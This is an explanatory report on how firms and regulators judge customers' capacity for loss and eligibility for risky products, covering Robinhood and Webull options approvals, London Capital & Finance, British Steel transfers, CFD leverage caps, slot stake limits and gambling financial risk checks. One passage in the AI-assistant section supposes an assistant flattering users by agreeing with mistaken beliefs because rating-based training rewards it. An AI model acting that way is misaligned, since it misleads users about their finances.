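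The missing information included customers' essential spending, their other pensions and their state pension. Without these facts, an adviser can't work out how large a loss the customer could absorb. Some firms were not assessing capacity for loss at all, 13 years after the FSA told them to in its guidance. Other files contained signs that a customer might be vulnerable, but the adviser had not recorded or explored them.

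These reviews do not show a clear trend. They covered different kinds of advice, and the 24 firms in the 2024 review were not a representative sample. The FCA has since found that many firms have made, are making or are considering changes in response to that review. According to FCA data summarized by the law firm CMS (2025), 22 of the largest advice firms reported delivering about 83% of the regular suitability reviews they had promised. In another 15% of cases the client declined or did not reply, and in fewer than 2% the firm made no attempt. These figures do not measure the quality of the suitability reviews, as Pinsent Masons, another law firm, pointed out, and a review may change nothing in the client's portfolio.

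There is even less evidence on whether the EU's rules worked. The first version of MiFID, which had its own suitability requirement, took effect in 2007. Reuter and Schoar thought it plausible that advice had improved as a result, but in 2024 they knew of no study that had used the change to test this.

### How far to trust a risk questionnaire

Advisers usually learn a customer's attitude to risk by asking, often with a questionnaire that converts the answers into a score. The FSA reviewed 11 such tools and found that nine were likely to give a wrong result in some circumstances.

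Some of the questions were bad. One asked customers to answer "yes", "sometimes" or "no" to the statement "Placing some of my money in risky investments is something I like doing", without specifying how much money or risk. Another asked when they would need their money back or start receiving an income from it, which could be two different dates.

The way firms scored customers' answers could make the fit worse. One firm let customers answer "neither yes or no" and gave that answer a middling score, so a customer who understood none of the questions could be classed as a medium-risk investor. Another firm put no money into shares in one risk category and more than half in the next category up, so slightly different answers could have moved half of someone's savings into the stock market.

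Two questionnaires with faults like these could easily disagree about the same person. The FSA's review can't show how often this happens in practice, because it considered possible customer scenarios and did not examine the psychological theory behind the tools. The FSA praised one tool that asked several questions about each concept and flagged contradictory answers for the adviser to discuss. This makes a questionnaire more internally consistent, but a customer can answer consistently and still be wrong about how they will feel after losing money.

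In the Canadian working paper, stated risk tolerance predicted behavior better than any other client trait. Compared with clients who called their tolerance "very low", those who chose "moderate" had 31 percentage points more in shares and those who chose "high" had nearly 40 points more, with other traits held constant.

However, these portfolios are a poor test of how clients would behave on their own, since an adviser helped to choose them. A better test would be whether clients who claim a high tolerance keep their shares in a crash. Advisers may also choose a fund first and then steer the client towards answers that justify it, which would make the questionnaire look more predictive than it is.

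Poor questionnaires alone can't explain the Canadian results. If the advisers had followed their forms, the forms would have predicted the portfolios almost perfectly, even if every answer was meaningless. The forms predicted the portfolios only weakly, so advisers departed from them, perhaps sometimes for good reasons. Because portfolios changed when clients had to change advisers, many of these departures must have reflected the adviser more than the client.

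### Which problems would an AI assistant inherit?

Mistaken beliefs seem the most likely to carry over to AI assistants. An assistant has no savings of its own, but it learns from human writing, which includes a lot of confident bad advice about money. Human advisers make different mistakes from one another, so Ben could get a second opinion from another adviser. If millions of people consult the same model, they may all get the same mistake.

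Such an error could also be harder to notice. The Canadian researchers detected advisers' influence by comparing advisers with one another, which would be impossible if everyone had the same one. Users' traits might then explain almost all the variation in their portfolios, even if the assistant had put 20 percentage points too much of every portfolio into shares. Testers therefore need to check whether an assistant's answers are right for each user, as well as whether they differ between users.

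An assistant's conflicts of interest would depend on how the company behind it makes money. Reuter and Schoar warn that financial technology could offer customized advice cheaply but could also build conflicts into algorithms that are opaque to households and regulators. But an assistant is much easier to audit than a human adviser. Mullainathan and colleagues had to train people and send them to appointments with advisers, whereas a tester could ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, changing one fact about the customer each time.

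An assistant may also tell people what they want to hear. Reuter and Schoar describe an audit in which life insurance agents in India went along with customers' mistaken beliefs, even when correcting them would have earned the agents a higher commission. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward the same habit. Ana likes options, and she might give a better rating to an assistant that agreed with her than to one that asked about her rent.

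An AI assistant would mostly remove the shortage of time, because it can ask about debts, pensions and job security at almost no cost, even for a customer with $3,000. Poor measurement would remain a problem, because Ana can misunderstand a machine's question as easily as one on a form. But the assistant could follow up on answers that contradict each other.

Even if tailored advice were cheaper, it would still have to be better than a good default. Reuter and Schoar describe a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon that for years let its members invest through brokers. Among the kind of people who tended to use a broker, those who had one took much more market risk than those who didn't, partly because many of those without one stayed in the plan's default, a very safe money market fund. The plan later removed the brokers for new members and offered target-date funds, which appealed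 to the same kind of people and were tailored only to the year in which someone expected to retire. The portfolios of the brokers' clients had carried about as much market risk as target-date funds for people of the same age, but had earned significantly less after fees and an adjustment for risk.

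## What did enforcement find when eligibility was checked by forms and algorithms?

Many people invest without an adviser, through an app that sets what they may trade based on their answers to a few questions. Several US brokers relied mostly on software to approve customers for options trading. The best-known case is Robinhood, a commission-free trading app that attracted many young people who had never invested before.

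### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood began offering options in December 2017. FINRA found that the firm relied on programs known internally as "option account approval bots" to decide who could trade options, with only limited oversight by its qualified supervisors.

The South Carolina Attorney General's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023) describes how applicants gave their income, liquid net worth, employment status, risk tolerance, investment experience and objectives. An algorithm then approved or refused them almost instantly, and no employee verified their answers.

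Robinhood therefore asked about capacity for loss, but the answer may not have counted for much. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC*, a settlement from January 2024, lists what a customer needed for the lowest level of options trading until September 2020:

- a margin account, which lets a customer borrow from the broker;
- a medium or high risk tolerance;
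- more than four completed orders, or some investment experience, or some experience with options.

None of these directly tests whether the customer can afford a loss. Ana, the former options trader with $3,000, could have met the experience requirement immediately, and Ben, the heir who had never invested, could have met it by placing five small orders for shares.

Robinhood's bots applied even these criteria badly. They approved some customers who had reported a low risk tolerance. They also approved customers who claimed more than three years' experience trading options but were under 21 according to Robinhood's own records. That much experience was impossible, because people must be 18 to open a brokerage account.

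Customers whom Robinhood refused for options trading could apply again with different answers. Massachusetts found that Robinhood often approved them minutes later without any further checks. By then the form was measuring how much the customer wanted to trade options rather than their risk tolerance or experience.

Robinhood staff checked some approved accounts by hand, but Massachusetts regulators called this process limited. In April 2020, more than two years after it launched options trading, the firm began a monthly review of all its options customers for inconsistent information.

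FINRA concluded that Robinhood had approved thousands of customers who failed the firm's criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs. In Massachusetts alone, Robinhood approved about 71,744 residents for options trading, and roughly two thirds of them reported limited or no investment experience. Many of these approvals may have followed the firm's rules, since "limited" experience was enough to qualify. Better software would have caught the impossible claims but still approved most beginners.

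#### What the $70 million was for

In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. This was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The settlement covered much more than options approvals. FINRA also found that Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information, had failed to supervise technology that broke down during the market turmoil of March 2020, and had not reported tens of thousands of complaints. More than $7 million of the restitution was for losses caused by misleading information, and more than $5 million was for the outages. That is nearly all of the $12.6 million, so little or none of it compensated customers for being wrongly approved by the bots. The case is strong evidence that the approval process failed, but it does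 not show how much money those failures cost.

The finding about misleading information covered the case of a customer who took his own life in June 2020. He had turned margin "off" in his account, and in a note he expressed confusion about how he could have bought securities on margin. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance.

Some people cite this death as an argument for stricter access to options, and a stricter test might have protected him. An accurate balance might have too, and every customer needed one regardless of age or experience. An AI assistant that trades would have an equivalent duty to report correctly what it has done and what the user owes, whatever the user's profile.

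#### After the approval

Robinhood charged no commission, but trading firms paid it for sending them customers' orders, so it earned more when customers traded more and nothing when it refused an application. Massachusetts also objected to features that encouraged trading, including digital confetti after a customer's first trade and notifications that directed people who had just funded an account to the stocks with the largest price changes.

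More than 200 Robinhood customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and 25 of them made a total of 125,790 trades, or about 5,000 each. A broker who had recommended those trades would have had to consider whether there were too many, but these customers chose the trades themselves.

Robinhood (2021) argued that showing people a list of companies, or telling them how their stocks had moved, was not a recommendation. It accused Massachusetts of treating Robinhood's customers as naive and of trying to bring back barriers that had kept new, younger and more diverse investors out of the markets. The firm had still dropped the confetti by the end of March 2021. It later paid $7.5 million to settle the state's charges, which by then also covered a data breach (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*).

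### The same faults at other brokers

FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2021070581401* (2023) describes failures at Webull, another trading app, between December 2019 and July 2021 that were very similar to Robinhood's. Webull agreed to pay $3 million to settle charges about its options approvals and complaint handling, also without admitting or denying the findings.

Webull required three years of options experience for "level 3" trading, which let customers combine several options in one trade. Its software checked only the customer's latest application. It approved more than 2,500 people under 21 for level 3, although none of them could have had three years of experience. A separate programming error gave basic options access to more than 9,000 accounts whose owners had said they had no investment experience.

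One customer applied for level 3 on his 18th birthday and claimed one to two years of options experience. Webull refused him for having too little experience, although he could not have had even that much. Two days later he claimed more than five years, and Webull approved him. A 19-year-old whom Webull had refused five times in a week immediately reapplied, claiming more than five years' experience, and was approved.

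Repeated attempts can defeat even a fairly good check. If a check catches 90% of false claims and each attempt is independent, someone who tries six times has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of getting through. Webull's applicants had better odds, since they could keep raising their claimed experience until the software accepted it.

Webull's supervisors reviewed too few accounts to catch the problem. They looked at fewer than 100 a month, even in months when the firm approved tens or hundreds of thousands. In May 2021 the firm added an automated tool to re-examine past approvals, but used it only to confirm that the approval system was working as intended. The system was never meant to compare a customer's age with their experience, so it could pass this check without doing so.

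From August 2021, Webull limited how often customers could apply and stopped them from suddenly claiming much more experience. It also added checks for customers under 25. These sensible changes resemble ESMA's suggestion that firms limit attempts at a knowledge quiz. But FINRA noted that only a small number of the wrongly approved customers had traded options at levels for which they were ineligible, so, as with Robinhood, the number of bad approvals is a poor measure of the harm.

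At a third firm, customers could qualify by passing an options exam or claiming enough years of experience. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* reports that it automatically approved hundreds of people who had raised their claimed experience by more than two years within twelve months. One customer's answers ranged from one year to more than ten. The firm paid $650,000.

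An AI assistant that refused Ana's options request because of her savings would face the same problem. She could open a new chat and say she has $30,000. A linked bank account might show that her claim was false, but it would not show whether Ben had traded options before.

### Taking the investor's word in Britain

British rules have also let people declare themselves eligible for risky investments. The Financial Promotion Order, which sets exemptions from the UK's restrictions on marketing investments, includes one for wealthy people and another for "self-certified sophisticated" investors. For many years, people could sign a statement that they were wealthy if they had an annual income of at least £100,000 or net assets of at least £250,000, excluding their main home and pension. They could sign one saying they were sophisticated if, for example, they had made more than one investment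 in an unlisted company in the previous two years. The FCA's own marketing rules used similar categories.

Investors needed either wealth or experience to qualify for the exemptions, but not both. If Ben had £300,000 in savings, he could sign as wealthy without ever having bought a share. Ana could sign as sophisticated if she had recently put small sums into two start-ups, even though she could not afford to lose the money.

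The collapse of London Capital & Finance (LCF) showed what could happen when nobody checked such claims. LCF sold mini-bonds, essentially IOUs from a company that promises fixed interest. Investors cannot easily sell them and may get nothing back if the company fails. LCF said it would lend the money to small businesses. According to the UK government's *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision*, more than 11,000 people had invested around £237 million when LCF collapsed in January 2019, an average of roughly £20,000 each.

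The FCA first raised concerns about LCF's marketing in January 2016, when the firm's website described it as "100% protected". LCF changed the wording. According to *Takeaways from the Gloster report*, an account of the official inquiry by the investment blog Bond Review, the FCA did not then verify that all of LCF's investors qualified as wealthy and sophisticated, or that LCF was lending to a diverse range of businesses. The blog argued that even a cursory investigation would have shown that neither was true. The FCA's *Independent investigation into London Capital & Finance* records that the regulator ordered LCF to withdraw its promotional material only in December 2018.

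Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, concluded that the rules on LCF's promotions were appropriate if firms complied with them. She blamed the FCA for failing to supervise LCF and found that the regulator's limited resources did not excuse the failure.

Self-certification was only part of the failure at London Capital & Finance (LCF). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had authorised LCF for credit-related business, and LCF used that status to attract investors to its bonds, even though issuing them was unregulated. FCA staff also tended to treat fraud as a matter for the police. *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc*, a report by the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, quotes Gloster's explanation that the FCA was "not joining up the dots between the information". In its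 response to the inquiry, the FCA apologised for its errors and acknowledged that many people had invested "money they could not afford to lose". Robinhood's and Webull's software had a simpler version of the same failure to connect information.

In January 2020 the FCA temporarily banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors, and it later made the ban permanent. Firms could still promote these bonds to people classed as wealthy or sophisticated, so the ban made the classification more important.

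The Treasury tightened the exemptions at the end of January 2024. It raised the thresholds to £170,000 of income or £430,000 of net assets, and two investments in unlisted companies no longer qualified someone as a sophisticated investor. Start-up investors objected that this would cut off funding for young companies, and in March 2024 the Treasury restored the old thresholds and criteria. It kept the new requirement that people who claim to be wealthy state their approximate income or assets on the form. Writing down a false figure takes more deliberate dishonesty than ticking a box, but the exemption still depends mainly on the investor's word.

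### British Steel and advisers paid to say yes

A human check can fail too. In 2017 members of the British Steel Pension Scheme, which promised them an income for life, had to make decisions about its future. They could transfer out, giving up that income for a lump sum to invest in a personal pension and bearing the investment risk themselves. UK law required anyone giving up guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000 to take regulated advice first, but they did not have to follow it.

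Professional Adviser reported that about 8,000 workers, around 18% of those eligible, transferred after taking advice. The FCA later found that 46% of the transfers were unsuitable. By comparison, less than 7% failed in the FCA's broader review of ordinary investment advice, though the two figures cover different kinds of advice.

The way advisers were paid probably explains part of it. Many pension advisers charged a fee only if the customer transferred, so they earned nothing by telling a steelworker to stay. The FCA banned most such charges in 2020. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report* concluded that an advice market meant to protect people making complex decisions had instead exposed many of them to unsuitable advice and significant harm.

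Compensation came late. The FCA set out the final rules of its redress scheme in November 2022, and the scheme began in February 2023. At least 1,870 former members have now received offers worth about £106 million in total, or roughly £57,000 each. Nazir, in *FCA's British Steel pensions redress scheme pays out just £8.7m*, broke the total down:

- £69.7 million from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, before the redress scheme began;
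- £19.3 million from a review that the FCA had ordered;
- £8.4 million through the Financial Ombudsman Service;
- £8.7 million from the FCA's redress scheme, which it had expected to pay £50 million.

About two thirds of the money therefore came from the compensation scheme, which pays the customers of failed firms and is funded by a levy on the rest of the industry, including advisers who had behaved well.

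The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* estimates that another 1,744 people received unsuitable advice but no offer of compensation, because they had not lost out financially. The FCA attributes the growth in such cases since 2022 to changing economic conditions. Higher interest rates had made a guaranteed income cheaper to replace, which reduced the calculated losses.

These 1,744 people still took an unsuitable risk, and a later change in the markets happened to rescue them. Anyone testing an AI assistant would also have to choose whether to judge a decision by its outcome or by what the assistant knew at the time. If an assistant puts Ana's savings into short-dated options and she makes money, the trade was still unsuitable for her.

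The Commissioner found that steelworkers had not been put back in the position they would have been in had they stayed in the scheme. In its March reply, the FCA (2026) acknowledged that unsuitable advice had caused members significant worry. It says it now works much more closely with the pensions regulator and other bodies, which helps it spot risky transfers sooner.

### Regulation Best Interest in 2026

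Regulation Best Interest covers brokers' recommendations, so its cases show what firms did with customers' information after collecting it. By the end of July, FINRA's running list of cases, *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*, included about two dozen that FINRA had brought under the rule in 2026 and only one that the SEC had brought.

The SEC's case was against David Lerner Associates, a Long Island broker whose representatives advised customers to sell mutual funds they had held for less than a year and buy new ones with an upfront fee. Investment Executive's *Firm settles RegBI breach with SEC* reports that these switches generated about $230,000 in sales charges between June 2020 and September 2024. The SEC alleged that the representatives had not adequately considered the costs, or whether customers could have avoided a new charge by switching to another fund in the same family.

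The firm paid $201,600 to settle, according to InvestmentNews' *David Lerner Associates botches Reg BI compliance, SEC claims* (2026). Of this, $126,500 was repayment of gains, $15,100 was interest, and only $60,000 was a penalty. The settlement was smaller than the sales charges, which makes it a weak deterrent.

Some firms had not reliably gathered or recorded facts about their customers. FINRA (2025) fined Supreme Alliance $80,000 partly because it had no adequate system for checking whether its representatives asked about customers' risk tolerance and other circumstances before recommending variable annuities, which are complex retirement products whose value depends on investments. It fined J.K. Financial Services $65,000 partly for not creating and keeping certain records of customers' investment profiles. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

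FINRA has also pursued individual supervisors. In March 2026 it settled with a firm's principal and chief compliance officer over recommendations of complex products, as described in Ashurst's *FINRA Enforcement Signals Higher Bar for Complex Product Supervision Under Reg BI*.

### The records that proved each case

Regulators could prove most of these failures because the firms had stored evidence of them, but in nearly every case the main enforcement action came years after the conduct began.

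| Case | Conduct began | Main action | Evidence that could prove the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | December 2017 | Settlement, 2021 | Customers' ages, their answers, and the times of refused and approved applications |
| Webull | December 2019 | Settlement, 2023 | Successive applications in which claimed experience jumped within days |
| London Capital & Finance | By January 2016 | Order to withdraw promotions, December 2018 | The promotions themselves, and proof of investors' eligibility if the FCA had asked for it |
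| British Steel | 2017 | Redress scheme, February 2023 | Advisers' files on each customer |
| David Lerner Associates | June 2020 | Settlement, May 2026 | Dates of fund purchases and sales, and the charges paid |

A regulator can easily prove that an answer is impossible given the customer's age, because it needs only that answer and a date of birth. To prove that a customer changed their answers to get approved, it also needs the earlier application, so a firm that overwrites old answers destroys the evidence. When a firm has no customer profile on file, a regulator can penalise it for the missing record but may never learn whether its advice was suitable. The FCA had this problem in its 2024 review of retirement advice.

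Complaints could have revealed some of the harm sooner. Webull searched customers' messages for words and phrases that might indicate a complaint. In December 2020 it received more than 88,000 written messages, and the search flagged only 15 for review. The company reported 69 written complaints to FINRA for that year. An AI company that relied on a similar filter could miss thousands of users telling its assistant that something had gone wrong.

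If an assistant grants permissions according to a user's circumstances, its developer would need to record the facts behind each decision, the source of each fact, any earlier answers that contradicted it, and the version of the rule in force. The developer would also need to record refusals. The third options broker showed refused customers a pop-up or an error message but kept no record of whom it had refused or when, so nobody could check whether it had refused the right people.

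## What happened when limits were tied to people's means, age or category?

Robinhood and Webull used forms to decide who could trade options, but approval did little to limit how much a customer could then lose. Some laws instead restrict the activity itself, for instance by capping the size of a bet or how much a customer can borrow to trade. These limits can apply to everyone in a class, such as all customers under 25, so a firm only needs to know who belongs to it. They can also depend on facts about one person, such as their debts. Class limits would be much easier for an AI company to run, so it matters whether they work as well as individual ones.

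| Rule | What it restricts | What the firm must know about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| EU limits on contracts for difference | Borrowing behind a trade, and the most a customer can lose | Whether they are a retail or a professional client |
| British limits on online slot machines | The stake on each spin | Whether they are under 25 |
| US ability-to-repay rule | Mortgages the borrower may be unable to repay | Income, debts and other finances, with evidence |
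| British financial risk checks on gamblers | Nothing automatically | Missed payments, defaults and debt plans |
| UK targeted support | The suggestions a firm may make | Enough to place them in a group of similar people |

### Capping the borrowing behind a trade

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on whether the price of something, such as a currency or a share, will rise or fall. Customers put down only a fraction of the value they are betting on, and this leverage multiplies both gains and losses. When ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, decided to intervene in 2018, national regulators had found that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money, with average losses per investor ranging from €1,600 to €29,000.

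ESMA (2019) listed five measures to protect retail clients: leverage caps, a rule that forces firms to close losing positions, a guarantee that customers can't lose more than the money in their account, a ban on incentives to trade, and a standard risk warning. The warning must state the percentage of the firm's own retail accounts that lose money.

Suppose Ana puts $2,000 into a CFD on the euro's exchange rate against the dollar. At leverage of 200:1, which some firms used to offer, she would control $400,000 in euros, and a 0.5% fall would wipe out her deposit. The EU limits allow at most 30:1 on major currencies, so she would control $60,000 and the same fall would cost her $300. If the euro kept falling, the firm would have to close her position once her account was down to half the required deposit, a loss of about $1,000. If the price fell past that point too quickly for the firm to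 react, she could lose the whole $2,000 but would owe no more.

Ana gets all of this protection without telling anyone what she owns. But the caps limit only her leverage, so she can still deposit her full $3,000 and lose it over a series of trades.

The 74–89% figure dates from before the limits, so it can't be used to measure their effect. A new count of losing accounts wouldn't be enough either, because it would treat a €500 loss the same as a €5,000 loss, and leverage caps are mainly meant to make losses smaller. A better test would compare the size of losses before and after the caps, preferably with traders the caps didn't cover as a comparison group. The guarantee that clients can't owe more than their deposit needs less testing, since the firm has to absorb any further loss.

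The limits gave firms a reason to move customers out of the protected class. A retail client can ask for professional status after meeting two of three conditions: frequent, large trades over the past year, a portfolio above €500,000, or at least a year of relevant work in finance. The firm must also assess the client's expertise. If Ana used to trade options for a living and still trades heavily, she might qualify and lose her protection, even though she has only $3,000. Ben's $300,000 would not meet the portfolio condition.

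ESMA warned firms not to encourage retail clients to request professional status. It counted any reward for switching as an incentive, and even a comparison of the leverage available to retail and professional clients. It also found that some EU firms were advertising that retail clients could move their accounts to affiliates outside the Union, and that some foreign firms were advertising non-compliant CFDs to Europeans online. The warning is good evidence that firms tried to get around the limits, but it doesn't show how many customers went along.

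Firms can also change the product. According to the law firm Harneys, ESMA considers "perpetual futures", leveraged contracts on assets such as Bitcoin, subject to the same limits if they meet the definition of a CFD. ESMA's original measures were temporary, but national regulators can adopt permanent ones, according to ESMA's *Product Intervention*. The Central Bank of Ireland introduced its own measure.

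### Lower stakes for younger gamblers

Until April 2025, Britain had no legal limit on stakes in online slot games. The limit is now £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. In its *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum* (2024), the culture department (DCMS) reported that some respondents had suggested basing the limit on each customer's finances. But the government decided that operators could not accept higher stakes even from customers who proved they could afford them.

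Age is a proxy for several things that a firm can't easily observe. DCMS argued that young adults have less disposable income, are often managing money for the first time, and have still-developing brains, which affects how they perceive risk. It cited a survey in which 1% of people aged 16 to 24 were problem gamblers, compared with 0.3% of everyone surveyed. The rate for young people is roughly three times as high, but the lower cap applies to about 99 people without a gambling problem for each person who has one.

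Critics called the separate limit age discrimination and worried it would set a precedent for treating people differently because of other protected characteristics. DCMS replied that equality law allows different treatment by age if there is an objective justification. The lower cap also interferes little with how most young people play. Only 2.1% of customers aged 18 to 24 staked more than £2 on over half of their spins, compared with 3.9% of older customers, so young adults were not unusually heavy stakers.

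The government also planned to make operators limit every customer to £2 if they could not reliably tell who was under 25. An AI company could similarly give the stricter permission to anyone whose age or circumstances it hasn't established, although this would give users a reason to hand over more information.

A cap on stakes limits how fast someone can lose money, but not how much they can lose in total. British rules require at least 2.5 seconds per spin, so a customer can make up to 1,440 spins an hour. They could stake £2,880 an hour at £2 a spin, or £7,200 at £5. If a game keeps 5% of stakes on average, the expected losses are £144 and £360 an hour. Someone with £3,000 in savings could still lose it all, but it would probably take many hours.

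DCMS forecast that the limits would reduce operators' revenue from online slots by about 5%. *Market overview* (2026), from Britain's Gambling Commission, compared January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits began. The amount that operators kept from slots after paying winnings instead rose by 12% to £773 million, while the number of spins rose by 7%. Operators therefore kept about 5% more per spin, roughly 3.1 pence instead of 2.9.

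The limits may still have worked. Slots gambling was already growing, and if the forecast was right, revenue would have risen by about 18% without them. Revenue is also a poor measure of harm, since most of it comes from small stakes. The number of sessions lasting more than an hour fell by 12%, but some operators had changed how they measured sessions. The published figures are not split by age, so they can't be used to judge the £2 limit on its own.

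National surveys are too broad to help much. The Gambling Commission found no signs of problem gambling in 76.1% of participants in 2023 and 76.9% in 2025, but these figures cover all adults and every kind of gambling. A more focused evaluation is under way. According to *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026), the regulator planned to publish a report by the end of 2026, using data from operators, a consumer survey and diaries kept by young gamblers.

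### Making lenders check that borrowers can repay

Before the financial crisis of 2008, some American lenders gave people mortgages without checking their incomes. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act, and since 2014 lenders have had to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that a borrower can repay. They must base it on records such as payslips and tax returns, not just the borrower's word.

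This is an individual assessment, but regulators attached a simple threshold to it. A lender got legal protection if the loan had certain safe features and the borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, were no more than 43% of their monthly income. Lenders could go above 43%, but the borrower might then sue them for failing to assess them properly.

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) measured the rule's effects by comparing loans just above the 43% threshold, which had suddenly become riskier for lenders to make, with otherwise similar loans below it. The paper studied mortgages too large for the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, because loans they could buy were exempt from the threshold.

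Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or about $600 to $900 a year on a $600,000 mortgage. The policy had a much larger effect on lending. Of every 100 loans that would have been above the threshold, about 15 were not made and another 17 were smaller relative to the borrower's income.

*How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit*, a Rice Business summary from Johnson's university, says the rule reduced access to credit "without reining in default rates". The researchers concluded that regulators had been wrong to assume a strong link between default and the ratio of debt payments to income.

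The link might be weak because the ratio ignores most of what determines how much loss a person can bear. If Ben lives mainly on his savings, his ratio could be worse than Ana's, even though he could keep paying his mortgage for years. The ratio also doesn't show who is about to lose their job. Regulators have since replaced the 43% threshold with a test based on the price of the loan.

A law article, *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020), defends the rule. It considers evidence on defaults during the crisis and on earlier state laws against predatory lending, and the rule's effect on "hard information", meaning facts a lender can document. Both sides could be right, because lenders had to verify incomes on either side of the 43% threshold. Comparing loans across it can show that the number was badly chosen, but not that verification was useless.

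An AI company could make the same mistake as the regulators if it based permissions on bank balances or incomes because they are easy to turn into thresholds. Users just below a threshold would lose a permission whether or not their balance or income predicts harm.

### Checking gamblers for financial trouble

Britain is preparing to use individual financial data in gambling. Under the planned financial risk assessments, when a customer's spending passes a threshold, an online operator will ask a credit reference agency about defaults, significant or multiple arrears, and any debt management plan. Passing the threshold won't stop the customer from gambling, but the operator will decide how to respond, for example by sending less marketing or helping the customer set a deposit limit.

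In *Financial risk assessments pilot*, Gambling Commission director Rhodes (2026) says the assessments are not "affordability checks", because they don't assess a customer's income or how much they can afford to gamble. They look for people who are already in difficulty, a narrower group than people with a low capacity for loss.

Ana and Ben show how different the two can be. Suppose their savings are in pounds. Once the scheme is fully in place, customers aged 25 or over will face an assessment if their net deposits exceed £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. Ana could gamble away all £3,000 over three months without triggering one. If she did trigger one, she would pass as long as she had kept up with her bills. Ben might fail if he had missed several mortgage payments after his wife's death, even though he could easily afford them.

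A separate, lighter check of public records, such as bankruptcies, applies at lower levels of spending, but Ana would probably pass that too. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that credit data is sensitive, so operators should see it only when spending is high. A stricter scheme would identify more people like Ana, but it would also require checking the finances of many more people who are in no danger.

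#### What the pilot tested

The pilot's second stage alone covered 860,000 accounts and around 1.7 million checks, according to InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success*. 97% of assessments were "frictionless", meaning that the customer didn't have to do anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected. Out of every 1,000 active accounts, fewer than 30 would need an assessment, and only about one of those would require extra steps. Some assessments weren't frictionless because operators had not properly verified the customer's identity.

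In the pilot, high-spending customers were also two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. This is a good reason to look more closely at high spenders, though it doesn't show that gambling caused their difficulties.

However, Rhodes points out that no assessment led to action on any customer, even during the pilot. The pilot therefore showed that operators could get the data easily, but not that anyone would gamble less, avoid debt or recover sooner as a result. An AI company could make the same error if it judged a system for estimating users' finances by how smoothly it ran.

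Operators complained that credit reference agencies sometimes disagree about the same person. Rhodes replied that this mostly happens because one agency understates a customer's difficulties, or because agencies add and remove warnings at different times. If she is right, the errors will tend to leave vulnerable people unprotected. People with little credit history will also usually pass the checks, because they have no missed payments on record.

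Operators also have a conflict of interest. High spenders bring in a large share of their revenue, and operators can use clean results to identify which of them still have good credit. The regulator plans to ban any commercial use of the data. It also hopes the assessments will replace some of the document requests that, according to the industry, already risk driving customers to illegal sites. But if an operator responds to a warning by simply closing the account, the customer may gamble somewhere with no checks.

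#### A cautious start

The Gambling Commission decided in July 2026 to introduce financial risk assessments in stages. *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) sets the first thresholds at £5,000 of net deposits in 24 hours for most customers and £2,500 for those under 25, and only the largest operators will have to comply at first. Fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed the £5,000 threshold. In the early stages the regulator will not punish an operator for failing to act on an assessment.

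The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of Financial Risk Assessments* (2026), described the pilot as "beset by unresolved issues" and questioned whether the approach was proportionate. The first stage still has no start date. In November, Tupikova's *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (2026) reported that the regulator had named the working groups and would confirm the timeline at the end of the year.

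### When individual advice costs too much

Individual assessment can also leave people without help because it is too expensive to offer them. Only about 9% of UK adults had received regulated financial advice in the previous year, according to the FCA's 2024 Financial Lives survey. Many others could probably have used some help, such as people who keep large sums in cash for decades or draw down their pensions too quickly. But a firm that told such a customer what to do might be giving a personal recommendation, which required a full suitability assessment, so many firms offered only general information.

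As with the small Canadian accounts, the problem is paying for the adviser's time. A $1,500 assessment would take half of Ana's savings and 0.5% of Ben's. A careful assessment of capacity for loss therefore often makes the least financial sense for the people whose capacity is lowest, and a rule that requires one may leave them with no advice.

The UK's answer is a regime called targeted support, which began in April 2026. An authorised firm can define a group of customers with similar circumstances and prepare a suggestion that suits the group. It then has to check only that a customer belongs to the group, but it must make clear that the suggestion is not individual advice. For example, a bank might suggest a diversified fund to customers who have no expensive debts and hold far more cash than they need for emergencies. Ben could get this suggestion, but Ana should not, because $3,000 may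 be all she has for emergencies.

This approach can fail because people in the same group can differ in ways the firm never asks about. Ben, for example, might be about to spend most of his inheritance on a house. The firm will make fewer such mistakes if it defines its groups better, but each extra question brings it closer to the full assessment it was trying to avoid. The regime is too new for us to know whether it leaves customers better off. The best reason for optimism is indirect evidence from Oregon, where target-date funds, which grouped people only by retirement year, compared well with brokers' individual advice.

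Cost is a weaker objection when an AI assistant assesses each user, but a company would still have to find out which answers predict harm.

### Which limits have better evidence behind them?

Class limits have the better record, mainly because they are meant to do less. A firm can enforce a £2 stake limit or a leverage cap by checking one fact, without predicting who will come to harm. The guarantee that CFD customers can't lose more than their deposit protects everyone who keeps retail status with a firm that obeys the rules. There is much less evidence that these limits reduce total harm, and none of the figures on slots or CFDs can separate the effect of the rule from the effects of other changes.

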